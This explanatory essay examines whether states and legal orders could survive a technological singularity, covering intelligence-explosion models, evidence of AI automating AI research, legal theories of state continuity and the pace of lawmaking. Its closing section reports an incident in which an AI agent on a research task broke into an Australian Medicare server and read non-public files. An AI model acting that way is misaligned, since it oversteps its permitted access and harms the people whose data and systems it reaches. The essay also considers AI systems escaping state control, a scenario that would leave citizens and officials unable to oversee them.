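# Government, law and the technological singularity: whether states could survive one and whether bans could prevent it

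## What a technological singularity would be

A technological singularity is a hypothetical future period in which machines more intelligent than people drive technological change and build still better machines, and people can no longer predict what will happen. Mathematicians, computer scientists and science-fiction writers developed the idea in the second half of the twentieth century. It entered politics when companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) began to report that their systems were doing part of the research behind newer systems. The idea raises the questions of whether existing states and legal systems could last through such a period, and whether governments could prevent it by outlawing the development of advanced AI. The answers depend on what a singularity would consist of and how close the world is to one.

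In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity becomes infinite or a formula is undefined, as 1/x is when x is zero. Writers on technology borrowed the word for a period of history when change keeps accelerating and the usual forecasting methods fail.

### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken codes alongside Alan Turing, set out the lasting form of the argument in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He called the machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more probable than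 not that someone would build one before the century ended.

Good's argument shows that a very intelligent machine could make an improvement, but not that improvements would keep coming, let alone come faster. If each gain makes the next one harder to find, progress may become very slow. The economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make this objection to Good in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, arguing that an explosion need not follow where returns diminish or a scarce input holds the process back.

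The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made "singularity" the usual name. His paper *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), written for a NASA-sponsored symposium, forecast greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and he said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Besides AI, the possible routes he saw included large computer networks, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. Vinge argued that people can test designs in their heads thousands of times faster than natural selection can test them through the survival and death of animals, and that minds able to do this even faster would leave humanity as far behind as humanity has left other animals. He called this a point where "our old models must be discarded", and he doubted that any government could forbid it.

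Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, brought the idea to a much larger public with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He defined the singularity as a period in which technological change is so fast and so deep that it transforms human life irreversibly, and he put it at about 2045. His evidence was long-run historical trends, above all the falling price of computation. The Oxford philosopher Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Kurzweil preferred an equation whose growth is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite, as it would at a mathematical singularity. Kurzweil preferred it because he could not see how a finite world would yield infinite knowledge.

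### Acceleration, feedback and the limit of prediction

Kurzweil, Good and Vinge combine claims that can be true or false separately. Kurzweil's main claim is that technological change accelerates. That could hold with people doing all the research, as it did for most of the history he plotted. Good's claim is about a feedback loop in which machines get better at improving machines. Such a loop might accelerate progress for a while and then fade, or accelerate progress in a narrow field such as software and leave the rest of the economy much as it was. Vinge adds that the future becomes unpredictable once minds greater than ours are making the decisions. The mathematician John von Neumann had talked in the 1950s of an approaching "singularity" in human affairs, but Vinge thought he meant ordinary progress. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of a singularity.

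Taken strictly, the claim about prediction would make it impossible to say whether states would survive a singularity. It would also leave no reason to prefer one law over another beforehand, since nobody could predict what either law would do. A weaker version is enough for most purposes. It holds that forecasts go out of date sooner than they used to, so officials have to act on information that is some months old about something that has since changed.

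### Chalmers's premises

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), rebuilt Good's passage as an argument with premises that a critic can attack one at a time. He wrote AI for machine intelligence at the human level, AI+ for intelligence beyond that of the cleverest person, and AI++ for intelligence as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument, lightly shortened, runs:

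1. There will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters.

Chalmers defined "before long" as within centuries and "soon after" as within decades, so his argument can succeed even if Vinge's dates are wrong.

He argued that human-level AI will come because the brain is a physical system that a computer could in principle imitate, and because evolution produced intelligence without design. The step from AI to AI+ depends on how the first AI is made. Parents produce a human-level intelligence by having a child, but they cannot refine that method to produce a superhuman one, whereas programmers can keep improving a computer program. The feedback loop comes in the step from AI+ to AI++, which assumes that a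 gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. This assumption is the most doubtful part of the argument, and economists have since tried to quantify it.

A "defeater" is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create better ones. Chalmers had in mind disasters, a lack of desire to continue, and active prevention. An effective ban would be a defeater, as would a war that destroyed the chip factories. The argument therefore leaves open whether governments could stop a singularity.

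### How developers build AI systems

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which consist of very many adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. A developer trains a network by running large quantities of text, images or practice problems through it and adjusting the parameters until its answers improve. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Developers install thousands of AI chips, processors built to carry out many such operations at once, in data centres. They use the same chips to run experiments and, after training, to run the finished model for users. According to one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, only about a tenth of the compute that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs.

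A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given date, so it loses the label as newer models overtake it. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters. Anyone with suitable hardware can run or modify it, and no one can recall the copies once they have been released.

AI capability grows through increases in compute and through algorithmic progress, which reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Training compute for notable models has risen four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and the world's stock of AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year. The estimates of algorithmic progress that Cunningham and colleagues collect centre on a factor of three a year, though one is as high as ten. At a factor of three, a model could be matched two years later with a ninth of the training compute it needs today. Any law that sets a compute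 threshold has to account for this decline.

### The feedback model

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building their successors. It is "full" when no human takes part, which is how *When AI builds itself*, by the Claude developer Anthropic, uses the phrase. An intelligence explosion is the stronger case in which the process accelerates. In the simplest model, a single number determines whether recursive self-improvement leads to an intelligence explosion.

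The variable *r* is the number of times AI software capability doubles when the cumulative research effort put into it doubles. While people do the research, *r* only describes how productive it is. If AI did all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the software's efficiency would in effect double the workforce.

Each doubling of capability takes more work than the one before it, by a factor of 2 to the power 1/*r*. Meanwhile the workforce has doubled. Dividing the extra work by the extra workers gives the length of the next doubling relative to the last. With *r* = 1.5 the work grows by a factor of 1.59, and half of that is 0.79, so every doubling takes about four fifths as long as its predecessor. With *r* = 0.7 the work grows by a factor of 2.69 and each doubling takes 1.35 times as long. At exactly 1 the two effects cancel. If the first doubling takes four months, the model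 gives these results:

| Value of *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the last | First four doublings (months) | Time for ten doublings, about a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 4, 5.4, 7.2, 9.8 | almost 18 years |
| 1 | 1 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 40 months |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 4, 3.2, 2.5, 2 | about 17½ months |

With *r* = 1.5, the shrinking intervals between doublings add up to 4 ÷ (1 − 0.79), or about 19 months. In the equation, infinitely many doublings occur before the 19 months are up and the curve becomes vertical, which is the mathematical singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects growth to become infinite in reality; something outside the equation must take over before then.

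The most prominent attempt to apply the model is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026). Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who pioneered neural networks, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They rely on earlier estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central values of *r* for three branches of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Using the averages, and a slightly richer equation in which adding researchers speeds up progress more than proportionally, they find that each doubling would take 76% as long as the last. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half, so that a year's progress at today's rate would take five weeks.

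That result is fragile. For two of the three branches, the 90% interval extends well below 1, where progress fizzles out. The data also come from years when compute was growing fast, so some of the gains attributed to better software may have come from the extra chips, in which case *r* would be lower on a fixed stock of chips. However, most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, which would raise *r*. Ho and Whitfill also had to use the number of people publishing papers as a proxy for research effort. Overall, the evidence favours a value above 1 but doesn't rule out one below it.

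### What the model leaves out

The equation leaves out chips, electricity and waiting time. Researchers have to test ideas by running experiments, and the benefits of some ideas appear only at large scale. Chan and colleagues write that if experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs, the limited data available suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion. Nobody yet knows whether experiments must grow this way. Long training runs can take three months or more, and adding researchers does not shorten them. Data can also run short. In mathematics and coding, a model can generate attempts and check them immediately, but in biology researchers have to wait for cells to grow. New chip factories and power supplies take years to build.

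In the 1980s, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a loop in which faster computers speed up the digital researchers who design computers. The first doubling of speed takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit within four years. Ord shows that, however large the gain on each trip around the loop, growth cannot reach infinity by any date if each trip must take at least some minimum time, even a very short one. Progress might still speed up enormously. In Ord's sketch, growth goes from an exponential at human speed to a much steeper one at machine speed as the loop shortens, then flattens when it reaches a limit.

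He lists several places where that ceiling might lie, including the physical limits of silicon chips, the best that neural networks can do, a lack of training data, and the energy of a single star. An explosion could also stall far below any of these because of a weakness in the AI that began it. The distinction between infinite and very fast growth may matter little to a legislature, since a tenfold rise in pace would come long before the difference showed.

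### The state of the loop in late 2026

AI systems already do much of the work of AI research. According to Anthropic figures reported by Chan and colleagues, AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported in September that Claude had led 26% of the work in Anthropic's index of research work in August, up from 1% in March. "Leads" means that the AI completes the work with only high-level human supervision. Both figures are Anthropic's measurements of itself, and neither measures how much AI speeds up research. If the remaining tasks are the slow ones, a laboratory can hand over a quarter of its work to AI and speed up only a little.

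Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and that a human researcher's daily work corresponds to roughly 500,000. This implies a potential workforce equivalent to 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. The estimate assumes that models can do expert-level research at today's running costs, which they cannot yet do.

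Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the strength of the loop. They score models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number, and calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point made AI research at least 15% more productive. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8, the index rose by 16 points, and Anthropic's engineers came to report that AI made them about four times as productive. That is a compounded gain of 9% a point, too little to sustain acceleration. The economists think even this figure is exaggerated, but they also think that the gain per point has been rising.

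Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was playing a growing part in building its successors.

Stronger evidence came on 5 November, when METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. The company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the 95% confidence interval for the speed-up as 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, but warned that this share was uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. In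 informal polls, staff with access to the best unreleased model estimated that they were about twelve times as productive as they would have been without AI. Earlier estimates had been lower. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz recalls one of "at least" 1.5 from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before.

The METR findings make it hard to argue that AI is only a convenience in research, but they do not settle whether *r* is above 1. Human researchers still directed the work, with AI mostly as their assistant, and METR judged AI not yet capable of highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training. Partial automation would speed up research at first whether or not *r* is above 1, but the value of *r* would determine whether the pace later kept rising without more chips or staff.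 METR saw no convincing sign of a major bottleneck in the coming year. Outsiders cannot fully check that judgement because, as thezvi notes, Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis from the published report.

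## What it would mean for a state or legal order to survive

The survival of a state can mean that its legal identity lasts, that it keeps its power, or that its citizens keep control of it. If AI research keeps speeding up, a state could survive in one of these senses but not another. For example, its constitution could still be in force even though no elected official had made a real decision in years. People who agreed on those facts could still disagree about whether the state had survived, and each could be right in the sense they meant.

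### Definitions of a state and of a legal order

In *Politics as a Vocation*, the German sociologist Max Weber (1919) defined a state as a human community that successfully claims a monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force within a territory. He defined the state by this means rather than by its purposes because political bodies have taken on almost every kind of task. "Legitimate" here means only that people consider the force legitimate. The monopoly is therefore compatible with ordinary crime, and with private guards, who may use force as far as the state allows. Weber added that rulers depend on the obedience of their staff, who obey partly for pay and social standing.

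International lawyers usually start from the *Montevideo Convention on the Rights and Duties of States* (1933), a treaty between American states. Its first article lists four criteria for statehood: a permanent population, a defined territory, a government, and the capacity to enter into relations with other states. Under Article 3, a state's political existence does not depend on recognition by other states.

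If the criteria were applied strictly, a state would end when it failed to meet any one of them. In practice, governments have been much slower to declare that a state no longer exists. The Estonian international lawyer Lauri Mälksoo (2022) describes three settled rules: a state remains the same legal person when its territory changes, when its government changes (even by revolution), and while a foreign army occupies it. After the revolution of 1917, Russia's communist government claimed to have broken with the tsarist state, at least regarding its debts. Other European governments rejected the claim and treated Soviet Russia as the same state.

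A legal order can end while the state survives. The Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Foundations of a Legal System*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), that every developed legal system rests on a rule of recognition, the test by which officials tell which rules are law. In his example, an Oxfordshire County Council by-law is valid because a minister's order authorised it, the order because a statute authorised it, and the statute because whatever the Queen in Parliament enacts is law. Nothing makes that last rule valid, and it exists only because judges and other officials use it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Positivism* explains that Hart placed two other rules alongside the rule of recognition, a rule of change for adding and altering laws and a rule of adjudication for deciding whether someone has broken one.

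Hart gave two conditions that together are enough for a legal system to exist. People must generally obey the rules that pass the system's test of legal validity, whatever their motive. Officials must accept that test, and the rules of change and adjudication, as shared standards and criticise one another for departing from them.

The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen, in *The Dynamic Aspect of Law*, traced a similar chain from a judge's sentence up to the constitution, and from there to any older constitution whose amendment rules produced it. The chain ends at a first constitution, which lawyers presuppose to be binding. For Kelsen, a revolution is any change to the constitution by a route that the constitution does not prescribe, whether a crowd or the government makes the change, and with or without force. Most of the old statutes usually stay in use, but Kelsen held that the new constitution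 has adopted them, as German law once adopted Roman law, so it is wrong to say that they remain valid. If the revolution fails, the old law still stands and the rebels are guilty of treason.

Hart was less strict. He thought that some revolutions only put unauthorised people into existing offices and leave the legal system as it was.

### Three tests of survival

These definitions, with one addition, yield three tests.

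**Formal continuity** means that the same constitution stays in force, changed only by its own procedures, and that the state remains the same legal person, with the same treaties and debts. It depends on how a change is made, regardless of the change's size. A parliament that follows the amendment rules could replace almost the whole constitution and preserve continuity, while a palace coup that altered one clause would break it, at least on Kelsen's view.

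A state or legal order keeps **effective control** if its officials can still get their decisions carried out. Weber's monopoly of force requires this, as do the Montevideo criterion of a government and Hart's condition of general obedience. Kelsen likewise held that a constitution loses its validity once people no longer "by and large" apply and obey it. Control is a matter of degree, and no exact moment marks its end. Hart wrote that events over a short time neither prove nor disprove the existence of a legal system, because the concept of a legal system allows for interruptions. In a singularity, a government might lose control for some months, and nobody could tell until much later whether the loss was temporary or permanent.

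**Accountability.** Citizens can still remove their rulers. This criterion is an addition, since none of the definitions requires it. A tyranny can meet Weber's definition of a state, and Kelsen held that law can have any content. Hart imagined a society in which only the officials accept the legal rules and everyone else obeys like sheep, who "might end in the slaughter-house", and he would still have called it a legal system. Accountability therefore measures whether something citizens value about their state has lasted. It applies only to states that were accountable to begin with, which excludes dictatorships.

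### Historical cases in which the tests disagree

| Case | Formal continuity | Effective control | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republic of Estonia, 1940–1991 | Yes for its legal personality, according to states that rejected the annexation | None | None |
| Germany after March 1933 | Yes on paper | Yes | Lost |
| Rome under the early emperors | Largely yes | Yes | Lost |
| Japan, 1945–1952 | Yes by procedure, though disputed | Shared with an occupying power | Gained |

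The Soviet Union occupied Estonia on 17 June 1940 and annexed it on 6 August, according to the OECD. For the next half-century the republic's officials could not enforce a decision in Tallinn. But the United States refused to recognise the annexation, and the republic kept a legal existence abroad. On 20 August 1991, during an attempted coup in Moscow, 69 members of the Supreme Council, Soviet Estonia's legislature, voted to confirm national independence. Their resolution, translated in ERR News' *Restoration of independence*, begins from "the continuity of the Republic of Estonia as a subject of international law". Estonians approved a new constitution by referendum in June 1992. Its preamble, as published in the state gazette Riigi Teataja (1992), cites the first section of the 1938 constitution as its basis.

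Many governments accepted the claim. The legal scholar Tanel Kerikmäe notes that they announced they would re-establish relations with Estonia, rather than establish them as they would with a new state. Some lawyers object that this continuity was a political fiction. Mälksoo describes a dispute between Krystyna Marek, for whom a state either exists continuously or is extinct, and James Crawford, who thought that a state can disappear and return as the same one. The practical gains were also limited. Estonia had concluded over 210 bilateral treaties between the wars, but Rein Müllerson, whom Kerikmäe quotes, pointed out that most such treaties were obsolete by 1991. Poland made a similar claim after 123 years without statehood and Algeria after about 130, but neither won international acceptance. Estonia's legal identity was useful in 1991, but it gave Estonians living in Tallinn in 1960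 no say in how they were governed.

In Germany the form survived inside the country. The Enabling Act of March 1933 allowed Hitler's cabinet to make laws, including laws that departed from the Weimar constitution. The Reichstag passed it with the two-thirds majority required for constitutional amendments, but the police had arrested the Communist deputies or driven them into hiding, and Nazi stormtroopers were in the building during the vote. By mid-July the Nazi party was the only legal one. The regime never repealed the constitution, and most judges and civil servants kept their posts and enforced the new laws effectively. But they came to treat Hitler's will as the highest source of law, which in Hart's terms was a change in the rule of recognition.

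Germany's legal personality lasted even longer. Kelsen argued that the German state ceased to exist in 1945, but Mälksoo reports that governments now regard united Germany as the same legal person as the Reich. By this test, Germany was the same state in 1925 and 1943 as it is today, so citizens who know only that their state will survive in this sense know very little about how they will live.

No single law like the Enabling Act marked the change in Rome. Augustus claimed to have restored the Republic, and the Senate still met and consuls still took office each year, but he commanded most of the legions. In AD 14 his successor Tiberius moved the election of magistrates to the Senate from the popular assemblies, where the rich had always counted for more. By the early third century, the jurist Ulpian wrote that whatever pleases the emperor has the force of law. The legal philosopher John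 Gardner explains in *Hart, H.L.A. (1907-92)* that such changes can happen because a rule of recognition is always customary, and officials who think they are only applying it gradually change it by accident.

Japan changed the substance of its constitution by following the old amendment procedure. The constitution of 1889 made the emperor sovereign and could be amended if he proposed a change and two thirds of each house approved it. American occupation staff drafted a replacement in about a week in February 1946. The emperor submitted it as an amendment, and both houses revised and passed it. The new constitution took effect in May 1947 and made the people sovereign. By Kelsen's reasoning, the legal order continued. The Japanese constitutional scholar Toshiyoshi Miyazawa disagreed. He thought that an emperor's constitution could not authorise the end of the emperor's sovereignty, and that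 a legal revolution had already happened in August 1945, when Japan accepted the Allied terms of surrender. Japanese ministries ran the country, though the occupiers could overrule them until 1952. Voters, who since 1946 included women, gained a power over their rulers that they had never had.

### Two imagined states

Suppose that AI systems draft every statute, budget and administrative order in a country, and ministers sign all the drafts. Elections are free and parties take turns in office. Formal continuity holds because the constitution authorises those ministers to sign. Effective control also holds by the usual measure, because officials carry out the orders and people obey them. But accountability fails if the drafts stay the same whoever wins, because voters can dismiss only the ministers, who no longer make the decisions.

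If AI systems write the drafts that ministers sign, whether the state has survived depends on whether ministers can refuse them. Ministers already sign much of what civil servants write, and a minister who can send back a bad draft is still governing. Ministers who cannot understand the drafts in time to object, or who have nobody else to write them, have only a formal power to refuse. An observer could check whether a change of government changes the drafts, or whether a ministry could work for a month with the AI systems switched off.

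Something similar has happened to the British monarch. As Hart notes, no law obliges the monarch to consent to a bill that both houses have passed, but by convention the monarch may not refuse. None has refused since 1708. Voters could remove the people who gained the monarch's power, but they could not vote out the AI systems that gain power in the imagined state. If Gardner is right about accidental change, judges might one day treat the AI draft as the law and the signature as a ceremony, even if no one had decided that they should.

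In another imagined country the elections are honest, the courts are good and the human citizens keep the law, but officials cannot inspect, tax or stop the AI systems that run on its territory. Formal continuity holds, and so does accountability in the narrow sense that citizens can vote out every official. Effective control fails, though how badly depends on what the AI systems do. A few data centres trading with one another would resemble a smuggling economy, which a state can tolerate. If AI systems ran most production and the power grid, official decisions would no longer determine what happened to the citizens, even if the citizens obeyed them.

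Weber defines a state by its successful claim to a monopoly on the legitimate use of force. That claim would fail if machines used force without permission and the police could not stop them, even if nobody thought the machines' force legitimate. The country might still keep its seat at the United Nations. Mälksoo observes that international lawyers continued to consider Somalia a state after it fell into anarchy. Voters in a country that could not stop the machines would also gain little by replacing officials, because the replacements could not govern the machines either.

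### Why observers confuse the tests

Hart observed that the statement "a legal system exists" covers several social facts that usually occur together. In an ordinary year, a democracy that passes one of the three tests also passes the others, so people get used to checking only one. Formal continuity is the easiest to check because the evidence is in published documents. Checking control requires observing how people behave across a whole country, and accountability may remain unproven until a ruler loses an election and has to leave.

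Rulers also have reasons to encourage the confusion. Augustus gained from the belief that the Republic was back, and the Nazis from the appearance of a lawful takeover. A government returning from exile may pass a law declaring that its legal system never lapsed. Hart saw nothing improper in such a law, which determines the rules courts apply to the years of exile. But it cannot settle whether the system existed in those years. People make the opposite mistake when they take calm streets and punctual trains as evidence that citizens are still in charge.

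### Whether continuity is worth having

One might object that a state's survival doesn't matter if a better order replaces it. Few people in Japan, for example, want the 1889 constitution back. If machines ran fairer courts and kept the peace more reliably than any parliament has, wanting to preserve the old state for its own sake would seem sentimental.

Defenders of continuity reply first that people rely on existing law when they sign contracts, save for pensions and lend money to governments, and that an abrupt break puts all of this at risk. Mälksoo attributes the strong presumption that established states continue to the same interest in stability. But contracts and pensions can outlast the constitution that first protected them, which weakens the argument. On Kelsen's own account, a revolutionary government can adopt the old statutes on its first day, and most keep a large part of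 them.

A stronger reply is that someone has to judge whether the new order is better, and that judgement may be wrong. Amendment rules make reformers persuade some of their opponents beforehand, and elections let citizens reverse the change afterwards. Being able to reverse a change would be worth more in a singularity, because forecasts of how a new arrangement would work would soon be out of date. Citizens would have reason to keep the power to remove even a machine ruler that seemed wise enough never to need removing, because they could not confirm its wisdom in advance or be sure that it would last. They might dismiss a good ruler by mistake, but they could correct that at the next election, whereas without the power they would have no lawful way to replace a bad one.

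The reply succeeds for accountability and for the control that accountability requires. It is much weaker for formal continuity. In Germany, the appearance of legality made it easier for judges and civil servants to keep serving a regime that had destroyed what the constitution was for.

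## Whether lawmaking, courts and regulators could keep pace

Being able to vote out a government does citizens little good if every government acts too late. Lawyers use the term "pacing problem" for the gap between how fast technology changes and how fast the law responds. Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011) brought together lawyers, ethicists and engineers to study it in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, more than a decade before AI systems wrote much software. A singularity would be the extreme case, because technology would speed up while legislators still read and debated at their current pace.

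### Which parts of law are slow

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, argues in his chapter *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* that many laws assume technology will stay as it is, and that the institutions that could revise them have become slower.

A legislature can deal with only a few of the issues before it in any session, and it often takes up a technical subject only after a disaster. Once legislators have passed a law, they may not return to it for decades. When Marchant wrote, every environmental statute in the United States was past the date by which Congress was due to renew it. Elections also impose a deadline, because a bill that has not passed when a Congress ends lapses, and its supporters have to start again with different members.

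Regulatory agencies should be quicker because they write detailed rules under existing laws, but a US agency normally has to publish a draft rule, invite comments and support the final version with enough analysis to survive a lawsuit. Legal scholars call this slowdown "ossification". Marchant notes that scholars still dispute its extent and causes, though he thought the road-safety regulator had apparently retreated from making rules altogether.

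Courts are slow on purpose. They follow earlier decisions so that people can predict how the law will treat them, and they allow appeals so that a higher court can correct mistakes. In 2001 the judges in the Microsoft antitrust case remarked that six years "seems like an eternity in the computer industry". The conduct they were considering was that old, and the software in dispute was already obsolete.

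These delays protect people. Notice lets a firm or a patients' group explain, before a rule takes effect, why it will fail, and debate makes a majority listen to its opponents. Anyone who wants faster lawmaking therefore needs to say which of these protections they would remove.

Not every new technology needs a new law, however. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes calls for new statutes, rules and agencies as a reflexive response to inventions from the printing press to generative AI. Existing fraud law, for example, still applies to fraud committed with an AI system. The pacing problem is worst when a law names a particular technology or sets a specific number. A Lawfare article calls early laws of this kind brittle, but warns that general wording can go out of date too. The US Copyright Act of 1976 covers works in any medium "now known or later developed", but courts have still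 struggled to apply it to AI.

### Collingridge's dilemma of control

Even a fast legislature has to know what to forbid. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change its course but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks* restates this as a tension between the conditions that favour knowledge and those that favour control.

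*Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* quotes Collingridge's passage and denies that it is a true dilemma. One reason to agree is that people can learn a technology's effects while they can still control it. The US government made seat belts compulsory in new cars only in 1968, when most American households already owned a car, but the rule still saved lives.

Faster technological change would shorten the period when regulators have evidence that a product is harmful and can still withdraw it. Suppose it takes three years to gather that evidence, and ten years for the product to become so embedded that nobody can withdraw it. Regulators then have seven years to act. If faster adoption cuts the ten years to two, the product becomes embedded a year before the evidence is ready. Open-weight models can be controlled only until the day they are published.

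Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), recalls facing the same difficulty. In 2023 and 2024 his company believed that AI might one day help people to make biological weapons, but it did not know what form the risk would take or how best to test for it. It feared that detailed rules would miss the real dangers, so it favoured laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures. By June 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules, and worried that governments' first steps were at least a year behind the technology. Amodei runs one of the companies that such rules would cover, so he has an interest in their design.

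### A century in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, ask readers to imagine that all the discoveries, inventions and political ideas of 1925 to 2025 had arrived in the decade after 1925. Every interval shrinks to a tenth, so physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Second World War lasts some seven months. The Cuban missile crisis takes 31 hours instead of thirteen days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who helped to negotiate, later wrote of the real crisis that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

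If people sped up along with technology, only the dates would change. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore offer a second version of their thought experiment, in which technology advances at its historical rate but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. This version is more relevant to law because notice periods, court terms and elections follow the calendar.

They think AI will probably compress a century of progress into less than a decade. They estimate that the total cognitive work AI can do is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total, so research effort would increase sharply once the two were comparable. The forecast shares the uncertainties of the feedback model, and they accept that slow experiments would hold some fields back. The thought experiment gives a sense of how many decisions officials would face if the compression happened, though it can't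 show that it will.

In *Governance In The Time Of The Technological Singularity* (2021), Braden Allenby, an engineering professor and one of Marchant's co-editors, asks what such a period would do to institutions. He treats a singularity as a scenario to think through rather than a prediction. He regards governments and cultures as ways of processing information that developed while the amount of information grew slowly, and he argues that they break when it grows exponentially. Overwhelmed people fall back on intuition and the stories of their own group, which undermines the rational voting that democratic procedures depend on.

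Allenby then lists signs that a singularity has begun, including self-accelerating technology, failing institutions and policies based on fantasy, and finds all of them present. The list is too easy to satisfy, since a pessimist could have found most of these signs in 1918 or 1968, and Allenby found them all more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. His idea of overload is more useful because investigators can look for evidence of it, such as warnings that nobody reads in time.

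### The timetable of the EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, on 21 April 2021. The Act entered into force a little over 39 months later, on 1 August 2024, and its first prohibitions did not apply until February 2025. Anthropic estimated in *When AI builds itself* that the length of task AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, it would double almost ten times in the 39 months legislators took to bring the Act into force. Ten doublings multiply the length by about a thousand, which would take AI from five-minute tasks to tasks of more than 80 hours.

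That calculation projects a recent rate and does not describe what happened between 2021 and 2024. Task length would have risen nearly fiftyfold over that period at the doubling time of about seven months that METR measured from 2019 to 2025. The tasks come mostly from software, and a model usually gets credit for a given length if it succeeds half the time. A thousandfold rise in task length would not mean that AI had become a thousand times more capable or dangerous, or that the law had become a thousand times more out of date. For example, the Act bans certain kinds of scoring based on people's social behaviour, and that rule needs no revision when models handle longer tasks.

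The 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models, but negotiators added them before the final vote, largely in response to ChatGPT. Near the end of the negotiations, Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023) suggested that AI would now probably come first on Marchant's list of fast-moving technologies. A slow procedure can accommodate one surprise of that size, but in MacAskill and Moorhouse's compressed decade, 39 months would contain more than 32 years of ordinary technological change, as if people in 1992 were writing rules for 2024.

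### The Medicare incident

On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), an unreleased OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The agent's task was to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian agency, it found a way to make the Medicare server carry out its instructions, read parts of internal program files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the official response from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages.

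| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since 18 June |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent opens non-public files | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach after a review of past runs | 55 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public tip-off address at Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 84 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived | 85 |
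| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness and take the portal offline | 89 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 93 |
| 6 October | A parliamentary committee questions OpenAI in Sydney | 110 |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public about the breach in late September. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a hearing of the Australian inquiry, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). He also agreed that the breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

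The 110 days are just under one four-month doubling, which is quick for a parliament. But the hearing produced answers and an apology, and no new rule. The government was still considering mandatory reporting of such incidents and plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

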